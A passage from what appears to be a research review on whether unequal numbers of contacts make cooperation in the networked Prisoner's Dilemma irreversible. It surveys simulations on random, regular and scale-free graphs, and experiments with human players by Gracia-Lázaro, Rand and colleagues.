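These results help explain why cooperation was reversible on the regular graphs studied in 2013. Under the Fermi rule, however, a cooperator next to a defector can always switch to defection, whereas under the discrete replicator rule it can be permanently safe.

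In *Absorbing phase transitions with memory in critical scaling*, Chhajed and Mohanty (2021) studied particles that move, reproduce and die. When the particles could reproduce, the population had a single long-lived state. When reproduction was suppressed, the possible arrangements split into groups that the population couldn't move between, and the long-lived state depended on how the population had started. Permanent cooperators may similarly make the outcome depend on the starting population.

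Hauert and Szabó considered a rule like the one used in 2013 but chose the Fermi rule. They note that preventing players from copying lower earners hardly affects the equilibrium share of cooperators but changes the fluctuations, which matter near the point of extinction. The gradual decline under the Fermi rule is therefore only indirect evidence about the discrete replicator rule.

It also concerns only the end of the sweep where cooperation dies out. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the two paths also separated near full cooperation. A random regular graph seems to protect cooperators less there, because they all have the same number of neighbours.

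### Several levels on real social networks

*Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks* (Holme, Trusina and colleagues, 2003) more directly supports a link between unequal degrees and a choice of cooperation levels. Its simulations ran the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on contact networks from two online communities, an email network and the network of a small karate club. Players followed unconditional imitation but also switched strategy at random, typically with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 per round.

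On regular networks, cooperation only fluctuated or oscillated rapidly around one level. On the social networks, it stayed near one level for long periods and then jumped to another, even though b hadn't changed. In one online network, a single player randomly switching strategy could trigger a jump, but the players whose switches had the largest effects all had at least 111 neighbours.

Unequal degrees alone weren't enough to make cooperation irreversible. In all three large networks, the best-connected players had fewer links to one another than expected from their degrees. When the researchers rewired a network without changing any degrees, the separate levels of cooperation disappeared.

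Removing the links among a few hubs reproduced the steps on a Barabási–Albert graph of 20,000 players. When the leading hubs are all linked to one another, they tend to adopt the same strategy and to spread it to most of the population.

The absence of steps on regular networks is consistent with the argument about frozen stars, because random switches to cooperation can free a population that would otherwise stay stuck. If a defector next to a star switches, the star's outer player beside it earns 2 instead of 1. At temptations below 2, other defectors next to that outer player may then copy it, and the star starts to grow.

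### A ring that survives but cannot grow

The rings of cooperators described earlier can survive on a regular graph at temptations below 2 under the discrete replicator rule. A calculation, rather than a published simulation, shows that they can't grow. Suppose six cooperators form a ring on a large random regular graph of degree 4 and everyone else defects. Such a graph has few short loops, so assume that each defector next to the ring is linked to only one ring member and to none of the other defectors next to the ring.

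An outsider that copies a ring member earns only 1, while its other three neighbours each earn b by exploiting it. These neighbours never copy it when the temptation b is above 1, so cooperation spreads only one step beyond the ring.

The same limit applies when degrees are unequal, because a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1 however many links it has. An outsider whose only neighbour is in the ring can still join permanently. Otherwise, an isolated ring can grow only through a shortcut, such as an outsider with links to two ring members or a link between two outsiders. Among 120,000 players with four neighbours each, only about 1 in 600 rings of six has one of these shortcuts.

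#### Would a sweep leave such a ring behind?

The ring is safe only if the players around its outsiders also defect. An outsider with a second cooperating neighbour earns 2b, more than the ring member's 2. The ring's 12 outsiders have 36 other neighbours between them. If every player cooperated independently with the same probability, the chances at any moment would be as follows.

| Share of players cooperating | All six ring members cooperate | All 36 surrounding players defect |
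|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | About 1 in 1,400 | About 3 in a million |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 64 million | 16 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 in a trillion | 70 per cent |

Rings fill up when cooperators are common, but are then exposed to attack. When cooperators are rare, the surroundings are safer, but new rings hardly ever form. Clustering among cooperators would make full rings more likely than the table suggests.

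A sweep could still end with a few isolated rings, but only if it went very close to full defection. Ten rings of six players, for example, make up only 0.05 per cent of a population of 120,000. If b then fell, cooperation would stay close to zero until b dropped below 1 or a rare shortcut let a ring grow.

#### Why the two paths might still coincide

Even a stuck ring doesn't produce a visible loop if cooperation was already close to zero at the same temptation while temptation was rising. This may be what happens on random regular graphs.

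Vukov and colleagues found that the temptation at which cooperation dies out falls towards 1 as players become less likely to copy someone who earned less. They explain that such mistakes help cooperation spread on these graphs, because a branch of cooperators can grow when someone copies a cooperator who earned less. Without mistakes, the branch stops growing, as it does on the ring.

Under the discrete replicator rule, players never make such mistakes, but copying is slow when the difference in earnings is small. Earlier simulations with this rule found cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on random regular graphs only within a narrow range of payoffs. If cooperation disappears when temptation rises just above 1 and returns when it falls just below 1, the paths for rising and falling temptation can look identical on a chart.

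On Erdős–Rényi graphs, cooperation survives up to about b = 2. This leaves a much wider range of b in which cooperation can stay high as b rises but is still low in a population recovering from near-total defection. On this view, degree variance contributes to hysteresis by sustaining cooperation at temptations where small groups of cooperators have trouble growing back. Another feature that sustained cooperation at those temptations might have the same effect.

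#### Short loops as an alternative explanation

Random regular and Erdős–Rényi graphs with the same average degree also differ in how many rings they contain. The expected number of rings of length L is about (k − 1)^L/(2L) on a random regular graph and ⟨k⟩^L/(2L) on an Erdős–Rényi graph. With an average degree of 4, the regular graph is expected to have about 61 rings of six players and the Erdős–Rényi graph about 341.

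Unequal degrees produce the extra rings, because a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected player. But a random regular graph of degree 5 also has about 341 rings of six, even though all its players have the same number of links. Comparing only graphs with an average degree of 4 therefore can't show whether the difference in hysteresis comes from the well-connected players themselves or from the extra rings.

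### Slow recovery that looks like hysteresis

Both the counterexamples and the results on unequal graphs need to be checked for the effect of sweep speed. The replicator equation shows that even the weak Prisoner's Dilemma can produce a misleading hysteresis loop when everyone meets everyone.

At b = 1.1, a population that starts with 99.9 per cent cooperators falls to 50 per cent in about 79 units of time. At b = 0.9, a population that starts with 0.1 per cent cooperators takes about 10,000 units to reach 50 per cent. The rise is slow because cooperators are so rare at first that they hardly ever meet one another, so they gain little from the lower temptation.

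A sweep that spent 1,000 time units at each step would show a large loop between these two values. The loop would disappear if the sweep spent long enough at each step, because only full defection is stable above b = 1 and only full cooperation is stable below it.

*Critical Hysteresis* explains that hysteresis can also appear when a state dies out gradually, because systems respond more and more slowly near a continuous transition.

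Takeuchi (2007), in *Scaling of hysteresis loops at phase transitions into a quasiabsorbing state*, measured how such loops shrink. The main simulations used a square lattice of active and inactive sites. Active sites could activate their neighbours, and inactive ones very occasionally became active by themselves. Takeuchi raised and lowered the activation strength at different speeds.

The loop's width was proportional to the sweep speed raised to a power of about 0.61, so a sweep 100 times slower would narrow the loop to about 6 per cent of its original width. Earlier experiments on liquid crystals had found similar loops that disappeared as the sweep slowed, and physicists had disagreed about whether the underlying transition was continuous.

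Takeuchi derives the power as 1/(β′ + 1), where β′ describes how the chance that a single active site starts a lasting spread rises beyond the threshold. If this chance rises linearly, β′ is 1 and the power is one half. Cooperation declines linearly on random regular graphs, which suggests that β′ is 1 for them. A sweep 100 times slower should then narrow any false loop to about a tenth of its width.

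The comparison suggests how much a false loop should narrow when researchers lengthen the waits. It isn't exact, because imitation never creates a cooperator where there are none to copy.

Small populations can cause a different error. If chance eliminates the last few cooperators, the resulting absorbing state looks like extreme hysteresis on a chart.

### Experiments that could settle the question

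A repeat of the 2013 sweeps should use the same turning points on every graph, such as 0.2 and 99.8 per cent cooperation. Three further graphs could help to separate degree variance from other differences:

- **A random regular graph of degree 5.** It has about as many short rings as an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 4. If its paths coincide while those on the Erdős–Rényi graph don't, the number of rings can't explain the difference by itself.
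- **A random graph on which half the players have three neighbours and half have five.** Its average degree is 4 and its degree variance is only 1. It would show whether a small amount of inequality is enough for hysteresis.
- **A graph of triangles with equal degrees.** Vukov and colleagues built one in which every player has four neighbours and belongs to two triangles.

The graph of triangles tests this most directly, because it could sustain cooperation over a wider range of temptations even though every player has the same number of contacts. Suppose one triangle cooperates and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2, and a defector in a neighbouring triangle earns b. If that defector copies the cooperator that the two triangles share, the shared cooperator then earns 3, while the third player in the neighbouring triangle earns 2b. If b is below 1.5, the third player may also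 copy the shared cooperator, and then both triangles cooperate.

Cooperation can therefore spread from a single triangle at temptations where an isolated ring on an ordinary random regular graph could not expand. In Vukov and colleagues' simulations, which used the Fermi rule, the graph built from triangles sustained more cooperation at low noise than the other four-neighbour graphs they compared. If cooperation on this graph also survived over a wide range of temptations under the discrete replicator rule, hysteresis there would refute even the narrow version of the claim that irreversible cooperation requires unequal degree. If the paths still coincided after the population had come close to both extremes, the case for that claim would be considerably stronger.

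## Experiments with people on equal and unequal networks

In most of the simulations above, players copy neighbours who earn more. People may not behave this way, so experiments are needed to test whether unequal numbers of contacts affect human cooperation. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues had people play the game on an equal and an unequal network and found almost the same level of cooperation on both.

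### A lattice and an unequal network

In December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma online at the same time. The software placed 625 of them on a square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16 and followed a power law with an exponent of 2.7.

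In each round, a student chose one action to use with every neighbour. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The temptation b was 10/7, or about 1.43. The instructions identified the actions by colour and didn't mention a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a student took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose, usually repeating the student's last action. The computer made about one decision in ten.

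The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. On both networks, cooperation began at around 60 per cent, fell quickly to around 40 per cent and then slowly to around 30 per cent. A later analysis, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), puts the final level at about 35 per cent on both. The students then played another 59 rounds with new neighbours each time, and cooperation was low from the start.

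Students with many neighbours cooperated about as often as those with few, but there were few hubs to observe. The power law implies that only about 17 students had ten or more neighbours and that the degree variance was about 4.6, compared with about 25 for a Barabási–Albert graph of the same size with an average degree of 4. The experiment therefore tested moderate inequality, and it ran only once on each network.

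Some real contact networks are more unequal than others. Masuda notes that people naturally have different numbers of contacts but not all social networks are scale-free. *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023) cites studies that found power-law degree distributions in social networks. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* refers to evidence of both single-scale networks and more unequal, broad-scale ones. This evidence doesn't establish how common either kind is.

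### How people decided

The students' choices depended more on what they had done in the previous round than on what their neighbours had done. The lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the data give the following chances of cooperating in the next round.

| Share of neighbours who cooperated | Lattice, after cooperating | Lattice, after defecting | Unequal network, after cooperating | Unequal network, after defecting |
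|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 48% | 31% |
| Half | 52% | 28% | 54% | 30% |
| All | 58% | 20% | 60% | 28% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, perhaps in order to exploit them. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had already found it on a smaller lattice with the same payoffs. In both experiments, some people defected most of the time and a few cooperated most of the time, whatever their neighbours did.

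The difference between a student's payoff and their neighbours' payoffs didn't predict what the student did next. This is the main departure from the simulations, where a hub's strategy spreads because neighbours copy high earners.

Suppose a hub with 50 neighbours, each of whom has two contacts, switches from defection to cooperation. The share of cooperators among each neighbour's contacts rises by 50 percentage points. According to the fitted lines for the unequal network, this makes a neighbour who has just cooperated about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate again, and one who has just defected about 1 point less likely to cooperate. If 39 per cent of the neighbours have just cooperated, the hub's switch adds, on average, less than one cooperator among the 50 in the next round. By contrast, under the discrete replicator rule, a successful cooperating hub could eventually convert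 nearly all of them.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations of 10,000 players who followed the rule from the 2010 experiment. Some mostly cooperated, some mostly defected and the rest were moody conditional cooperators. For any given mix of the three types, cooperation settled at the same level on a square lattice, an Erdős–Rényi graph and a Barabási–Albert graph, and in a well-mixed population. For example, if 59 per cent of players mostly defect and 5 per cent mostly cooperate, their formula gives about 24 per cent cooperation on any of these graphs.

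The graph still affected how much each player earned, but earnings did not influence later choices. The model also can't predict what would happen at another value of the temptation b, because payoffs matter only through the decision rule, which the researchers had measured at a single value.

#### What the students could see

The way the 2012 experiment displayed earnings may have hidden the hubs' advantage. The software divided each neighbour's earnings by that neighbour's number of contacts, then multiplied by the viewer's number of contacts. For example, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, eight of whom cooperated, would have earned 56 units. A neighbour with two contacts would have seen this as 56/16 × 2, or 7 units. If that neighbour had earned 10 units by defecting against the hub, the hub would have appeared to earn less.

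The students were paid their total earnings, but the payoffs they saw for their neighbours were effectively averages. In simulations, averaging removes most or all of the advantage of scale-free graphs, even when players copy higher earners. The similar levels of cooperation on the two networks are therefore weak evidence against payoff copying. Stronger evidence is that the students didn't respond to the payoff differences they saw. They might have responded to a hub's much larger total, which an experiment showing total earnings on an unequal network could test.

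### When a fixed network helps

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested whether people cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours. The weak-selection threshold described earlier, b/c > k, guided their work, where b/c is the benefit-to-cost ratio per neighbour. The players in each session formed a ring, and each had the same number of neighbours, k.

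| | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Rand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One lattice and one unequal network | Rings with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours per player |
| Participants | 1,229 school students | 109 people at Yale and 1,163 online workers |
| Players per network | 625 and 604 | About 8 at Yale and 24 online |
| Independent sessions | One per network | 13 at Yale and 48 online |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 51 | 50 at Yale and 15 online |
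| Cooperating with a defector | Costs nothing | Costs 10 points |
| Neighbours' earnings on screen | Adjusted for number of contacts | Total |

In an experiment at Yale, each player had two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours but declined when the researchers reshuffled neighbours every round.

The online experiment combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours (k). Cooperation stabilised when b/c was greater than k and kept falling otherwise. In the stable sessions, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation again declined when the players were reshuffled, even when b/c exceeded k.

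A higher b/c also makes cooperation more worthwhile on any network, so Rand and colleagues checked whether that alone explained the result. After they controlled for b/c, cooperation in the final round was still higher when b/c exceeded k, but the evidence was weaker (the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.047).

Rand and colleagues point out that people could produce the same threshold without copying high earners, if they cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. With two neighbours and a benefit of 60 points, cooperating costs 20, so one cooperating neighbour more than covers the cost. With six neighbours and a benefit of 40, cooperating costs 60, so a player needs two cooperating neighbours to avoid a loss.

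They also argue that most earlier experiments failed to find a benefit from fixed networks because their payoffs didn't meet the condition. For a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the equivalent of b/c is (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). With R = 7, T = 10 and P = S = 0, this is 17/3, or about 5.7. That is too low for the 2010 lattice, where everyone had eight neighbours. It is high enough for the 2012 lattice, where everyone had four, but cooperation declined there too.

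Rand and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the decline in cooperation in the 2012 experiment. The experiment had only one run per network, and school students may have tried out different actions more often than older participants. The adjusted earnings on the screen can't explain the decline on the lattice, because everyone there had four neighbours and therefore saw the others' actual totals. The condition b/c > k may therefore help cooperation but not be sufficient for it.

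The two studies conflict less over the effect of unequal numbers of neighbours, because Rand and colleagues tested only networks where every player had the same number. Their results show that keeping the same neighbours can help cooperation, but not that giving some players more neighbours does.

Contacts may matter more when people can choose them. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), players could break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Cooperation stayed high when they could do this often, but not when they could do so only occasionally.

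### A model in which neighbours have little influence

Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, try to explain why experiments and evolutionary models disagree. In their model, people change strategy mainly for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. Mittal and colleagues first calculate how much cooperation there would be without social influence, then add a small correction for the network.

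They apply this to behaviour observed on a lattice where everyone had eight neighbours. If people ignored their neighbours, cooperators would switch to defection 51 per cent of the time and defectors to cooperation 20.2 per cent of the time. Cooperation would then settle at 0.202/(0.510 + 0.202), or 28.4 per cent.

The correction depends on what people respond to:

- If they respond to the share of neighbours who cooperate, social influence adds 6.9 percentage points on any network, for a total of about 35 per cent.
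- If they respond to the number of cooperating neighbours, it adds 2.2 points plus about 0.6 for each neighbour the average player has. Cooperation is then about 33 per cent with an average of four neighbours and 35 per cent with eight.

In both cases, degree variance has no effect on overall cooperation because people respond only to what their direct neighbours do. If they copied high earners instead, they would also respond indirectly to their neighbours' neighbours, who determine how much the direct neighbours earn. This indirect influence would make unequal degrees affect cooperation.

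The lattice data can't show whether people respond to the share or the number of neighbours who cooperate, because everyone had eight neighbours. If they respond to the number, someone with 16 neighbours would cooperate about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for someone with two. The 2012 experiment found no clear trend like this, but it had too few hubs to rule one out.

Mittal and colleagues also examine players who do copy higher earners, using the Fermi rule, but who often switch strategy at random. When payoffs have only a weak influence, their result for the weak Prisoner's Dilemma is that interactions raise cooperation above one half only if

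b < (κ − 1)/(κ + 1),

where b is again the temptation and κ is halfway between the average degree and the average degree of a player's neighbours. With an average degree of 4, this limit is 0.6 on a random regular graph and about 0.64 on an Erdős–Rényi graph. On a Barabási–Albert graph with 120,000 nodes, it is roughly 0.8, assuming that linked players' degrees are unrelated. Unequal degrees therefore help, but not enough to favour cooperation when b is above 1 and the game is a dilemma. When random switching is rare, by contrast, very unequal networks can favour cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

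The simulations and the experiments could therefore both be right about the conditions they cover. This is plausible, but the evidence about people comes from one set of payoffs on a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, so it doesn't show how people would respond to hubs with visibly high earnings.

### Would people show hysteresis?

None of these experiments raised and then lowered the temptation while the same group kept playing, so they can't show directly whether human cooperation is reversible. The 2012 experiment used the same payoffs throughout, and Rand and colleagues varied the benefit only between sessions.

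The observed behaviour suggests that people would not get stuck in defection as simulated players do. Players who only imitate can't start cooperating when there are no cooperators to copy, but people often start cooperating on their own. In Rand and colleagues' online sessions, defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation about one time in six.

The fitted lines for the 2012 lattice imply an even faster recovery. If everyone defected in one round, 35 per cent would cooperate in the next and about 37 per cent in the round after that, which is the long-run level. At fixed payoffs, a population following this rule would quickly reach the same level of cooperation wherever it started.

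But people's habits can change. The number of students who rarely cooperated grew during the 2012 experiment, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors. Cooperation also didn't return to 60 per cent when the second phase began, though the students knew that their neighbours would change every round. If disappointed people remain defectors after the temptation to defect falls, cooperation could be hard to restore even on a network where everyone has the same number of contacts.

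An experiment on hysteresis would have to separate it from the gradual decline in cooperation that occurs even when payoffs stay constant. The temptation to defect could rise and then fall for some groups, fall and then rise for others, and stay constant for the rest. Running all three treatments on both equal and unequal networks, with several independent groups in each condition, would show whether cooperation follows a different path when temptation rises than when it falls, and whether unequal degrees make the difference larger.
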